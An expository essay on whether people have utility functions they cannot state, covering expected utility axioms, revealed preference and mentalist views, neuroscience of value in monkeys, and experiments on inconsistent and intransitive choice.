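# Whether People Have Utility Functions They Cannot State

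## What a utility function is and why people find it hard to state

In economics and decision theory, a utility function assigns numbers to options, with higher numbers for more preferred options. Economists use utility functions to predict what people will buy, health researchers use them to compare treatments, and philosophers use them to explain what makes a choice rational. Few people can state their own numbers. When asked how much better one job or state of health is than another, people often give answers that are vague, that change by the next week, or that conflict with something they said a minute earlier. Trying to find these numbers by asking people questions or offering them choices is called elicitation. When elicitation goes badly, the questions may be at fault, or the person may not have had such numbers in the first place.

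### From preferences to numbers

To prefer tea to coffee is to judge tea the more desirable of the two. Economists use the word more broadly than most people do, for a comparison that takes into account everything the person cares about. Suppose Bonnie wanted to go out with her friends but stayed home because she had promised to babysit. In ordinary speech, she preferred to go out. The chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* explains that an economist would say she preferred to stay home, because she had promised. The options also need full descriptions, since for almost everyone the choice between beer and coffee depends on whether the drink comes with breakfast or after mowing the lawn on a hot afternoon.

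Preferences form a ranking if they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two options, the person either prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity means that someone who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, also finds C at least as good as A. Jill, the chapter's example, writes her options on lined paper, with better ones higher up and equally good ones on the same line. Each option has a line because her preferences are complete, and only one line because they are transitive. She can then number the lines however she likes, as long as the numbers rise towards the top of the page. These numbers give her an ordinal utility function, in which only the order of the numbers has meaning. The proof that this works for any finite set of options is a simple representation theorem, which shows that any preferences obeying certain axioms can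 be described by a utility function. The proof doesn't require Jill to consult the numbers or to feel anything in proportion to them.

Ordinal numbers aren't enough to rank gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two even gambles, one between options numbered 2 and 4 and another between options numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if only order matters, Jill may renumber the top option from 5 to 10, which raises the second average to 5 and makes the second gamble look better, even though her preferences among the options haven't changed.

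In the early twentieth century, economists known as ordinalists wanted to give up numerical utility altogether. This looked like a serious problem for expected utility, the rule that a gamble is worth the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities, because without numbers there is nothing to average. Frank Ramsey solved the problem in 1926. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, he saw that an observer can learn more about a person's utilities from choices under uncertainty than just their order. John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944.

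### The axioms and a worked example

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences among gambles fit the expected utility rule exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

1. Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles, in the sense above.
2. Transitivity: the comparisons never run in a circle.
3. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
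4. Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then swapping A for B inside a larger gamble, and changing nothing else, never makes that gamble worse.

The proof also assumes that people value a lottery whose prizes are other lotteries the same as a simple lottery with the same overall chances, which rules out enjoying the gambling itself. Critics have attacked most of these assumptions. Continuity, for instance, seems to imply that a person would accept some small chance of death for $10, and many people say they never would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.

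The encyclopedia's example of measurement uses three holidays, and it serves here with a different number. Someone likes Amsterdam (A) least, Bangkok (B) better and Cardiff (C) best. Offer this person a choice between Bangkok for sure and a lottery that pays Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise. If Cardiff is nearly certain, the person takes the lottery. If Cardiff is very unlikely, the person takes Bangkok. Somewhere between lies a switching point at which the two are equally good, and for this traveller it is 60%. Give Amsterdam the number 0 and Cardiff the number 1. Then

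u(B) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

The choice of 0 for Amsterdam and 1 for Cardiff was arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 20 and Cardiff at 70, Bangkok would be at 50, which is still 60% of the way up. In general, if u describes a person's preferences among gambles, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, since they differ only in their zero and their unit. Changing the zero and the unit doesn't affect the relative size of gaps, so on any permitted scale the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is one and a half times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff.

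The number came from a gamble, so it reflects the person's attitude to risk as well as to holidays, and it doesn't establish that the first step brings one and a half times the pleasure. It also can't be used to compare people, because a traveller who would be thrilled to go to Cardiff and one who sees it as the least bad option may both answer 60%.

### "Somewhere between 50% and 70%"

The traveller might answer, as people often do, "somewhere between 50% and 70%". The axioms imply a single switching point, but this answer gives a range of 20 percentage points. *Objections to the VNM utility theorem, part 2* (MacIver, 2013) describes the same thing in a moral case that weighs teachers against students' lunches. One choice is obviously worse at one end of the trade-off and obviously better at the other, with a "biggish region in between where we just don't know".

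There are three ways to read such an answer, and most of the evidence about utility functions bears on the choice between them.

1. *Bad measurement.* The traveller has a definite switching point, say 58%, and cannot find it by introspection. The range is a margin of error. If someone put the question many times, the answers would scatter around 58% and their average would come close to it. The scatter is noise, meaning variation in answers that does not come from a change in what the person prefers.

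2. *Another rule.* The traveller has a stable ranking of all the gambles, but it does not follow expected utility. Suppose that this person treats a stated 60% chance as if it were 50%. Bangkok then sits only halfway up the traveller's own scale, although the switching point is 60%, and the calculation above gives the wrong number. Questions built on other gambles will generally give other wrong numbers, each of them sincere and repeatable, and a range is a natural way to sum up answers that will not agree. Prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses and distort probabilities, is the best-known rule of this kind.

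3. *No ranking.* Below 50% the traveller prefers Bangkok and above 70% the lottery. In between, neither is better and the two are not equally good either. Theorists call such preferences incomplete. Better questions will not narrow the range, because there is nothing inside it to find. Under pressure the traveller may still name a figure, but it will be a constructed preference, one formed while answering the question.

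A single vague answer fits all three readings. MacIver's "don't know" is a report from introspection, and someone with a definite value but poor access to it would report the same. Experimenters can tell the readings apart by seeing how people respond when they repeat the question, change its form, or let people decline to answer.

The right reading may also differ from one choice to the next. Completeness is plausible when the options are all investment portfolios, but much less plausible when someone must compare making two more people literate with helping two more people live to sixty, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

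A definition of preference can also settle too early whether people's preferences are complete. Some economists take a preference to be only a choice or a disposition to choose, so that utility summarises behaviour and is not a quantity in the head. On that view preferences are always complete, whatever the traveller says, because a person who must choose always ends up doing something. Most philosophers take preference to be a judgment that explains choice, which leaves open whether a person always has such a judgment.

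### The weak claim and the strong claim

"People have utility functions" can mean two things. The weak claim is that some stable ranking, and hence some ordinal utility function, describes a person's preferences. The strong claim adds that the person's ranking of gambles follows expected utility. People often mistake evidence against the strong claim for evidence against both.

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the case in the early 1950s; the figures here are the encyclopedia's. A lottery has 100 tickets. In the first choice, a person can have $2,400 for certain, or else a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 tickets and nothing on the last one. In the second choice, the person can have $2,400 on 34 tickets or $2,500 on 33 tickets, with nothing on the rest. Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the 33 tickets for $2,500 in the second. Let $0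 have utility 0. If these people follow expected utility, their first choice implies

u($2,400) > 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.66 × u($2,400), and so 0.34 × u($2,400) > 0.33 × u($2,500).

Their second choice implies 0.33 × u($2,500) > 0.34 × u($2,400), the opposite of what their first choice implies. No utility values can satisfy both inequalities, so the strong claim is false of these people.

The weak claim still holds for such a person, who can rank all four options on Jill's lined paper: the certain $2,400 at the top, then the gamble that almost always pays, then the 33 tickets for $2,500, then the 34 tickets for $2,400. That list is complete and transitive, so the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 are an ordinal utility function. But there is no way to calculate this person's number for a gamble as the weighted average of the numbers of its prizes. In terms of the traveller, bad measurement is compatible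 with both claims, another rule contradicts only the strong one, and a real absence of ranking contradicts both, at least for the options it affects.

The weak claim can still fail. Suppose a buyer compares cars A and B on speed, B and C on safety, and A and C on beauty, because each pair brings a different feature to mind. The buyer may then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no assignment of numbers can represent those preferences. A defender of the weak claim can always remove the circle by counting "car A when the alternative is B" and "car A when the alternative is C" as two different options. But if this is always allowed, no behaviour could count against the claim, and it would be empty. The philosopher John Broome proposes treating two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other.

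The weak claim also depends on preferences being "stable". Economists usually assume that preferences change rarely and do not depend on how someone frames the options. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* calls that independence of context "scarcely tenable even as an extreme idealization". If this is right, the effect of how questions are worded is a bigger problem for the weak claim than anything Allais found.

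### Describing, measuring and advising

A clumsy questionnaire that fails to elicit someone's preferences does not show that the person has none, just as a broken thermometer does not show that a room has no temperature. But if several careful questionnaires all fail in the same way, that begins to suggest something about the respondent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents expected utility mainly as a standard for rational preference, while its entry *Descriptive Decision Theory* treats the same formula as an account of how people actually choose and reviews its best-known empirical failures. Some economists think the axioms are good approximations, with only unsystematic departures, and others use them only as a point of comparison. People's failure to choose this way doesn't refute the standard, just as mistakes in addition don't refute arithmetic, but a good standard doesn't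 show that anyone follows it either. The standard may also require less than the description assumes. Many theorists see nothing irrational in being unable to rank two options, and most, following the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, require only that a person could fill the gaps without breaking the other rules.

A written utility function has the same ambiguity. It can be one of four kinds, and an objection to one kind may not apply to the others. A *descriptive* function is a direct best guess at what a person wants. An *empirical* function is the output of a fixed calculation on data such as past purchases. A *prescriptive* function is what an observer concludes the person's function ought to be, perhaps after more reflection than the person has given it. An *operational* function is one that a program runs to make decisions, whether or not it matches anybody's values.

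Nobody carries a finished table of utilities for every possible holiday. If people have utility functions at all, they compute most of the values only when a decision comes up. Being unable to recite a value therefore proves little. Most people cannot recite 17 × 24 either, but it has a definite answer. The comparison with arithmetic holds only if people reach the same result each time and by every route. If a traveller's utility for Bangkok comes out at 0.5 when the question takes one form and at 0.7 when it takes another, the traveller is not retrieving an answer in any useful sense.

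### Where the numbers go

Health researchers use a version of the holiday question called the standard gamble. A patient chooses between living with a condition for certain and a treatment that brings either full health or death. The chance of full health at which the patient switches is the utility of the condition, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. Health economists multiply that utility by years of life to compare treatments. Suppose a cure costs $10,000 for each year of full health it provides. If the condition has a utility of 0.5, the cure gains 0.5 units a year, at $20,000 per unit. If the utility is 0.7, it gains 0.3 units, at about $33,000 per unit. A patient who answers "between 50% and 70%" could have either utility, and a health service with a spending limit between the two prices would fund the cure at the lower price and refuse it at the higher one.

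Governments face this problem when they value things that have no market price. *Valuing Environmental Resources*, by Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, lists studies that used people's stated values to estimate the worth of wetlands, water quality, groundwater and forest wildlife. It also lists complaints that the answers capture attitudes rather than behaviour, that the questionnaires leave out important information, and that context sways the results.

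The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the problem is bad measurement, designers of surveys and decision software should ask more questions and average the answers. If people follow another rule, averaging will only make the wrong number more precise, and the analyst has to model the rule and correct for it. If people have no ranking, the single figure the software prints is partly the designer's choice, and printing the range would be more honest.

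## Whether utility is a quantity in the head or a summary of choices

Many economists treat a utility function as a short description of what a person chooses. Many philosophers, and some neuroscientists, think it describes something inside the person that produces the choices. On the first view, people who cannot state their utilities have only failed to describe their own behaviour, which is common and means little. On the second view, their failure might be a clue that there is no utility function in their minds to report.

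### What the proofs establish

Jill numbered her own list, but an observer can also build an ordinal utility function for someone without their help. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* describes Marianne, who likes bread best, then bananas and pineapple equally, then carrots, then apples. The observer can number each food by counting the foods it is at least as good as, including itself. Apples get 1, carrots 2, bananas and pineapple 4 each, and bread 5.

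Marianne takes no part in any of this. Nor does a traveller have to calculate the numbers in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. An observer could find the traveller's utility of 0.6 for Bangkok by offering enough choices, even if the traveller had never heard of utility.

So people's inability to state a utility function isn't evidence that they lack one. The theorem doesn't show that they have one either, because we need experiments to find out whether anyone's preferences obey the axioms.

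Qiaochu's *Against utility functions* (2014), posted on LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality, urges people to stop using the term "utility function" in discussions of human ethics. In the comments, Qiaochu adds that the theorem hides assumptions that people constantly violate. An agent would have to know probabilities and utilities with perfect precision, compute the utilities before the decision is due, and make a single plan at the beginning of time for everything it will ever do. A commenter replies that the theorem assumes none of this, and that the list describes one kind of agent, which chooses by checking its possible actions against an explicit table of utilities.

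The reply is right about calculation, but the axioms still require the traveller to have a definite comparison between Bangkok and the lottery at 59.9%, at 60.1% and at every other chance. A traveller can have all these comparisons without being able to name the chance at which their preference switches. But if they have no comparison at all for chances between 50% and 70%, their preferences violate completeness and the theorem does not apply.

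Another commenter notes that making one plan now, with an instruction for every contingency, is mathematically equivalent to deciding as one goes along. That is true, but such plans are enormous. Suppose that on each of ten days a person hears one of two pieces of news and then takes one of two actions. A full plan names an action for every sequence of news the person could have heard so far. There are 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 such sequences, so the number of plans is 2 to the power of 2,046, which has 616 digits. Nobody compares that many plans, so if people's choices fit the theorem over long periods, they must be making those choices in some other way.

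### Choosing as if

In *The Utility Analysis of Choices Involving Risk* (1948), Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage argued that people may choose between gambles as if they compared expected utilities, even if they don't do the calculation. They compared these people to an expert billiard player who makes shots as if he knew the equations for the paths of the balls. An observer can use those equations to predict the shots, even if the player knows no mathematics. On this reading, people's failure to report their utilities doesn't count against the model, but many wrong predictions about their choices would.

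Ten years earlier, Paul Samuelson had set out to free economics from anything economists could not observe. His approach, revealed preference theory, starts from choices and identifies when a ranking can account for them. The condition is that someone who picks x when y is available never picks y without x from any set that contains both. (Picking two options means being willing to take either.) If a person's choices from every set satisfy this condition, one complete and transitive ranking fits them all. The ranking is complete because the person picks something from every pair. To see that it is transitive, suppose the person has picked x with y available, and y with z available, and is then offered all three. If the person picks z, they must also pick y, and if they pick y, they must also pick x. So x is always among the picks, and x ranks at least as high as z. Sydney Afriat later showed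 how to construct a utility function from a finite set of such choices.

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended an extreme version of this approach in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* quotes their statement that "the terms 'utility maximization' and 'choice' are synonymous". They argue that evidence from psychology or brain science cannot refute an economic model, because the model does not describe what goes on in the brain. If they are right, a traveller's shrug is not evidence against the model either.

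Beck (2024) separates two claims in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*. One is that economists should use only choices as evidence. The other is that a preference is just a pattern in choices. The second claim would justify the first, since there would be nothing beyond the pattern to look for. But someone could also use only choices because they distrust what people tell them, while believing that preferences are real states of mind.

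### Beliefs, judgments and dispositions

Defining preferences by choices is a problem because people's choices also depend on their beliefs. At the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, Romeo takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead, although she is alive and he could elope with her. If choice defined preference, he would prefer death to eloping with Juliet. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* uses this case to argue that nobody can infer preferences from choices without assumptions about beliefs. The chapter also points out that people have preferences about things they can't choose. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy's decision whether to propose to Elizabeth depends on how much he prefers being accepted to being refused, but whether to accept is her choice.

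*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) accepts part of this objection by allowing beliefs into the description of the options, but not into the definition of preference. Romeo then chooses between death and life without Juliet, because those are the options he believes he has, and his choice reveals which he prefers. This gives a sensible answer, but it loses the theory's original attraction, which was that choices are observable. An observer in the tomb who saw Romeo take the poison would not know which options he was choosing between without also knowing what he believed.

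Critics also object that a pattern of choices can't explain the choices in it. If preferring the vegetarian dish just is choosing it, then "she chose it because she preferred it" explains nothing. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that the objection relies on a theory of explanation that defenders of revealed preference should reject. On her unificationist alternative, an account explains by bringing many separate facts under a few patterns. A single utility function would then have some explanatory value if it covered hundreds of choices, but hardly any if it covered only one.

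Mentalists think a preference is a state of mind that combines with beliefs to cause choices. The philosopher Daniel Hausman defines it as a comparative evaluation that takes in everything the person considers relevant. On his view, being unable to say which of two options is better is a more serious problem than being unable to state numbers, which only mark places in a ranking. If preferences are judgments, people should usually know their own, so someone who sincerely reports having no judgment has given some evidence of a gap in the ranking, though not conclusive evidence, since people can be wrong about their own minds.

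Franz Dietrich and Christian List defend a less demanding mentalism. They are functionalists, who identify a mental state by what it does rather than by what it is made of or how it feels. On their view, any state that combines with beliefs in the right way to produce choices is a preference, and the person may have no conscious access to it. A person's failure to report a preference is therefore weaker evidence against it than on Hausman's view, but it is still some evidence, because a state that guides choices normally guides speech too.

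Thoma's example, as Beck presents it, is a woman who drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. A consistent ranking of her choices needs finely described options, such as "tea before an important meeting" and "coffee on a quiet day". But she doesn't have to form any attitude to those options. On the quiet day she just thinks that she likes coffee. *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* concludes that even people who want to explain choices by beliefs and desires should read preferences as the economists do. So for Thoma, the absence of a conscious ranking counts against the mentalist reading of the model, but the model can still be used to summarise behaviour.

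Beck rejects this argument for its assumptions about functional states. The weak point seems to be the premise that a preference must play the same role as an everyday desire like wanting coffee. A functionalist can say that the woman is disposed to switch to tea before a meeting, whether or not she thinks about it, and that this disposition is part of her preferences. Beck also argues that functionalism has the practical advantages that Thoma claims for the behavioural view. Both views let economists ignore the details of how people decide and apply one theory to agents who decide in very different ways.

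In *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental* (2019), Francesco Guala treats preferences as dispositions to choose that depend on beliefs and can have very different causes in different agents. The cause is a state of mind in a person, but it may be a voting rule in a committee. A committee can have a stable disposition to fund roads before parks even if no member could write down its utility function and no mind contains one. For Guala, then, a failure to report a utility function counts against the model only if the disposition is also unstable.

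### A function that fits everything

If utility functions don't have to be in anyone's head, everyone can seem to have one by definition. A commenter on *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, a 2010 LessWrong post, shows how to build one for any agent whose behaviour a computer could reproduce. At each moment, the construction uses whatever process produces the agent's actions to find the next one. It gives that action utility 1 and every other action 0, then picks the action with the highest utility. The result behaves exactly like the agent and always maximises utility.

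Another commenter replies that this "is not a model of anything". To know which action gets the 1, an observer must already know what the agent will do. All the predictions come from the original process, and the utilities are labels added afterwards. The first commenter answers that a common format makes it easier to compare different kinds of agent. It may, but translating a model into a new format isn't evidence that people have utility functions. The comments on *Humans don't generally have utility functions* mention an even less informative function, which gives every outcome the same number. It fits any behaviour, since someone indifferent between all outcomes may do anything.

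*Private and Public Preferences* (1990) describes the same trick in ordinary language. It is a truism that a man who joins a riot against the government would rather riot than not. It doesn't follow that he wants a change of government, because he may think it dangerous to stay out of it. The claim that actions reveal preferences is either trivially true or interesting but sometimes false.

The objection fails if the function must stay fixed from one choice to the next. Suppose someone chooses once from every pair in a list of options, with no ties. Three options make three pairs and eight possible patterns of choice, six of which fit some ranking. With five options, 120 of the 1,024 patterns fit. With ten, only 3.6 million of about 35 trillion fit, or roughly one in ten million. Someone who tossed a coin for each pair of ten options would almost never produce choices that fit a ranking,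 so even the weak claim rules out most possible patterns of choice.

The strong claim rules out more, because setting the traveller's utilities at 0 for Amsterdam, 0.6 for Bangkok and 1 for Cardiff determines every preference between gambles on those cities. A 30% chance of Bangkok, with Amsterdam otherwise, is worth 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. A 20% chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, is worth 0.2. The traveller must therefore prefer the second gamble, which an experimenter can check. As a commenter on *Against utility functions* observes, there are vastly more ways to order gambles than utility functions, so if a person has a utility function, an observer can infer some of their preferences from others.

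This works because the utilities belong to outcomes. If they belonged to actions, each new action would need a new number that could not be derived from the old ones. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives an example from the stock market. Hillary Clinton had proposed shutting down private prisons, and when Donald Trump was elected instead, shares in the companies that run them rose sharply. Investors wanted higher returns both before and after the election, and only their beliefs about these companies changed. An economist who held the preference fixed could have predicted what they would do.

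A fixed utility function still needs a fixed list of options. *Humans don't generally have utility functions* mentions that people value a toaster more when a more expensive toaster is next to it. Counting the toaster alone and the toaster beside a more expensive one as two different options would keep the ranking consistent, but Broome's rule forbids splitting options without a rational ground, and the second toaster doesn't provide one.

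### Whether another model would do better

*Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* grants that an "insanely complex utility function" could in principle model a person, but argues that better models exist. Following the philosopher Tim van Gelder, it objects that utility theory doesn't explain where utilities come from or why they change, and doesn't address the hesitation and distress of making a decision. The post recommends decision field theory, which Busemeyer and Townsend published in 1993.

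Decision field theory starts from ordinary expected utility and adds attention. In the post's example, action A yields 200 units of utility if one event happens and −200 if a second event does, while action B yields −500 and 500. If the first event has a probability of 60%, A is worth 0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 200 = 40, B is worth −0.6 × 500 + 0.4 × 500 = −100, and an expected utility maximiser always takes A. In decision field theory, the person thinks about one event at a time. Each thought about the first event favours A by 700, and each thought about the second favours B by 700. The person acts when the running total in favour of one action reaches a threshold.

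In a simple version, each thought has a 60% chance of being about the first event, independently of the others. Someone who acts on the first thought takes A 60% of the time. Someone who waits until one action is three thoughts ahead takes A 77% of the time, and someone who waits for a lead of ten takes it 98% of the time. The full theory adds other features, such as a starting bias from past experience and rewards and punishments that weaken with distance.

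This person would vacillate when answering a survey, but would answer a more important question more consistently. Yet the utilities of 200, −200, −500 and 500 stay fixed throughout, which the post describes as a remaining flaw. So the theory is a serious rival to expected utility as an account of how people deliberate, but it isn't evidence that people lack utilities. It describes how someone with definite utilities could sound vague, which is the "bad measurement" reading.

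A downward-sloping demand curve can't show that the individuals behind it have utility functions. As the economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1962, people who choose at random also buy less when prices rise. If shoppers with $20 each spend a random share of it on apples, they buy 10 on average at $1 an apple and 5 at $2. One commenter defends the simpler model on the ground that microeconomics predicts behaviour well, since people buy less of something when its price rises and rent caps cause housing shortages. Another commenter calls such predictions trivial, but Becker's point is a better reason not to rely on them here.

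People's preferences may run in circles even though no one has got rich by trading with them. In theory, a person who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x will pay a small fee for each swap and end up with the original item and less money. In practice, as one commenter notes, most people suspect a trick and turn down clever-looking bets.

Preferences can form a circle even when every part of a person is consistent. A commenter on *Humans don't generally have utility functions* suggests thinking of a person as a committee whose members each have a utility function. Suppose the first member ranks three cars A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. By two votes to one, the committee prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No single utility function fits these choices, even though each member has one. Finding utilities in the head therefore doesn't guarantee that they combine into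 one function for the whole person.

Critics also object that many preferences do not exist until someone asks about them, and that it is odd to distrust what people say about their values while trusting what they say about imaginary gambles. The first objection does not rule out a utility function if people work out the same answer whenever a decision comes up. Economists reply to the second that they prefer real decisions to either kind of answer. That is fair, but it means abandoning the standard gamble for health, since no researcher can offer patients a real chance of death.

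Qiaochu has the more practical worry that people who think they know their utility function may be badly wrong and then act on it. Someone who is consistently wrong can do more damage than someone who wavers. Even if people have utility functions, this is a reason not to treat the first one they write down as authoritative.

### Recordings from the brain

If utility is a mental state with a causal role, something in the brain may play that role. In *Neurons in the Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value* (2006), Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad looked for it in monkeys. They offered two monkeys repeated choices between different amounts of two juices while recording from 931 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. They used the choices to measure how much each monkey valued one juice relative to the other. If a monkey takes one drop of juice A over three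 drops of B, but chooses A and B equally often when offered four drops of B, then one drop of A is worth four of B to that monkey.

Some neurons fired in proportion to the value of one of the juices on offer. Others tracked the value of the chosen juice on the common scale, firing about equally for one drop of A and four drops of B. A third group responded to which juice the monkey chose, whatever the amount. The responses didn't depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right, or on which way the monkey had to look to choose it, so the neurons probably weren't just preparing a movement.

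That experiment did not involve risk, so it bears on value in general and not on expected utility. William Stauffer, Armin Lak and Wolfram Schultz added risk in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* (2014). They measured two monkeys' certainty equivalents for gambles over juice. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that is exactly as good as the gamble. If we assign a utility of 0 to no juice and 1 to the largest amount, an even gamble between the two has a utility of 0.5, and so does its certainty equivalent. The certainty equivalent of an even gamble between that amount and no juice has a utility of 0.25, and further even gambles between amounts with known utilities fill in the utility curve.

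Both monkeys sought risk when the amounts of juice were small and avoided it when the amounts were larger. Their utility curves also predicted the certainty equivalents of new gambles, as a fixed function should. The researchers then recorded from dopamine neurons, which fire more when a reward is better than expected. The neurons' response to juice depended on how steep the monkey's utility curve was at that amount, so it reflected the extra utility and not just the extra juice.

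The two monkeys could not state their utilities, but their utility curves still predicted their choices. This directly shows that an agent can have a usable utility function without being able to report it. People might be in the same position, because introspection doesn't reveal the firing rates of neurons.

Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv dispute that these recordings show the brain represents value. In *The Case Against Economic Values in the Orbitofrontal Cortex (or Anywhere Else in the Brain)* (2021), they argue that the brain may not represent value on a common scale, or at least may not normally use it to choose. Researchers infer value from choices, but many processes can produce the same choices. An animal might follow a rule of thumb, or it might learn what to do in each situation by repeating actions that turned out well, without computing what each option is worth. A neuron whose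 firing rises with value may be responding to something else that rises with it, such as attention or excitement.

Correlations alone can't settle this, but interventions can help. *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causally Related to Economic Choices* (2020), by Sébastien Ballesta, Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues, reports experiments that applied electrical currents to the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys. Weak currents biased the monkeys' choices as if the currents had raised the value of particular offers. Strong currents made the choices more erratic. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the region merely registers attention or excitement after the fact. They are weaker evidence against direct learning, because a current could also disturb a learned rule for choosing between juices.

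Even if the defenders of value neurons are right, their evidence comes from trained animals that repeatedly made the same few kinds of choice for juice. A traveller choosing between Bangkok and Cardiff has usually made that choice once or never, and nobody has recorded from the neurons that would have to encode how much the traveller values each city.

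## Repeated choices and choices from budgets

Experimenters cannot record the neurons behind most of a person's choices, but they can offer the same choice many times. If the person chooses according to a single ranking, the answers should agree with it, apart from some noise.

### The same bet, many times

In 1949 the statistician Frederick Mosteller and the psychologist Philip Nogee ran one of the first experiments of this kind, published as *An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (1951). Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* describes the design. Ten Harvard undergraduates and five National Guardsmen saw hands of poker dice and the odds of beating each one. They could bet 5 cents on rolling a better hand or refuse to play. The prize varied from offer to offer, and each subject faced the same offers repeatedly over several months.

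Someone with a definite switching point would refuse every prize below it and accept every prize above it. These subjects were that consistent only for the smallest and largest prizes. *Estimating Utility Functions* (Knowles) reports that in between was a range, known as the "zone of inconsistency", where they sometimes played and sometimes didn't. In one set of results discussed in *Noisy Cognition and Economic Decision Making* (Woodford 2022), the largest prize was about three times the smallest, and the share of acceptances rose gradually over that range. A traveller who answers "somewhere between 50% and 70%" might behave similarly if asked often enough.

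Mosteller and Nogee treated the prize at which a subject accepted a bet half the time as the point of indifference. They took the idea from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who ranked lights by which one a viewer called brighter more than half the time. They then used the odds to calculate the prize's utility. Suppose refusing to play has utility 0, losing 5 cents has utility −1, and the chance of winning is one in three. Indifference then means that 1/3 × u(prize) − 2/3 × 1 = 0, so the prize has a utility of 2. The resulting curves predicted responses to more complicated bets reasonably well, though not as well as they had hoped, and the zones of inconsistency were wider for those bets.

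A few years later, Donald Davidson, Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel found that subjects who had chosen one option over another nearly always did so again. Knowles quotes the experimenters' explanation that the gambles were simple, a one-cent change was large compared with the stakes, and a session took about two hours. With steps that large, an experiment can miss a narrow range of amounts in which people choose inconsistently. Even so, the contrast with Mosteller and Nogee suggests that people's consistency depends heavily on how complicated the options are and how close together they are.

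In *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data* (1994), John Hey and Chris Orme asked 80 people to choose between the gambles in each of 100 pairs, and repeated the same questions on another day. About a quarter of the answers changed between the two days.

### Fixed utilities with noise

The usual way to reconcile such answers with a fixed ranking is a random utility model. Each option has a fixed utility plus a random part that changes every time the person chooses, and the person takes the option with the higher total. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, explain that different assumptions about the random part lead to different formulas. A normal distribution gives the probit model. A Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve, gives the logit model, in which the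 probability of choosing the better option is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/s)).

Here d is the difference between the two utilities, and s is the size of the noise. If d/s = 1, the person chooses the better option 73% of the time. A person asked twice will therefore choose the better option once and the worse option once 2 × 0.73 × 0.27 = 39% of the time, even though the utilities stay fixed. If d/s = 4, the two answers conflict only 3.5% of the time.

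So people can contradict themselves often and still satisfy the weak claim. The model also explains why repeating a question helps when the problem is bad measurement. With d/s = 1, an experimenter who asks the same question five times and takes the majority answer finds the better option 88% of the time.

But a high rate of contradiction doesn't show that this model is right. Hey and Orme's figure of one in four would result if people picked the better option 85% of the time on every question. It would also result if they answered half the questions with perfect consistency and tossed a coin for the rest, in which case they might have no ranking for half the pairs. Mosteller and Nogee's gradual curves are some evidence for noise, because a person with no preference inside the zone of inconsistency would have no reason to accept more often as the prize rose. However, a gap in the ranking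 whose edges moved from day to day would also produce a gradual curve.

The noise may also enter earlier, when people take in the prizes and chances, which matters when researchers use gambles to test expected utility. The model describes choices repeated "under identical conditions", in the words of *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (1964), by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, but a person may see a gamble differently the fifth time than the first.

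### Preferences that run in circles

Fixed utilities with noise still rule out some patterns of choice. If someone chooses A over B more than half the time, A must have the higher utility. If they also choose B over C more than half the time, A must have a higher utility than C, so they must choose A over C more than half the time. Psychologists call this condition weak stochastic transitivity.

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky looked for people who violate transitivity. His first gamble offered a 7/24 chance of $5.00. Each of the next four raised the chance by 1/24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, so the last offered an 11/24 chance of $4.00. He displayed the chances as slices of a disc, which made neighbouring gambles look about equally likely to win. Many of his subjects had circular preferences: they usually took the larger prize when choosing between neighbours,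 but the better chance when choosing between the first gamble and the last, where the difference in chances was obvious.

Tversky asked about each pair 20 times, so a few careless answers can't explain the pattern. He showed that some people have circular preferences, but he had chosen his eight subjects from a group of eighteen because they had shown signs of them, so the result doesn't show that such people are common. Even this finding may be weaker than it looks, because Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 with a more careful statistical test and found a significant violation of transitivity for only one of the eight. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, mention a 2021 reanalysis in which more than half of the subjects were classified as transitive under some rules for when split choices between two gambles count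 as a tie.

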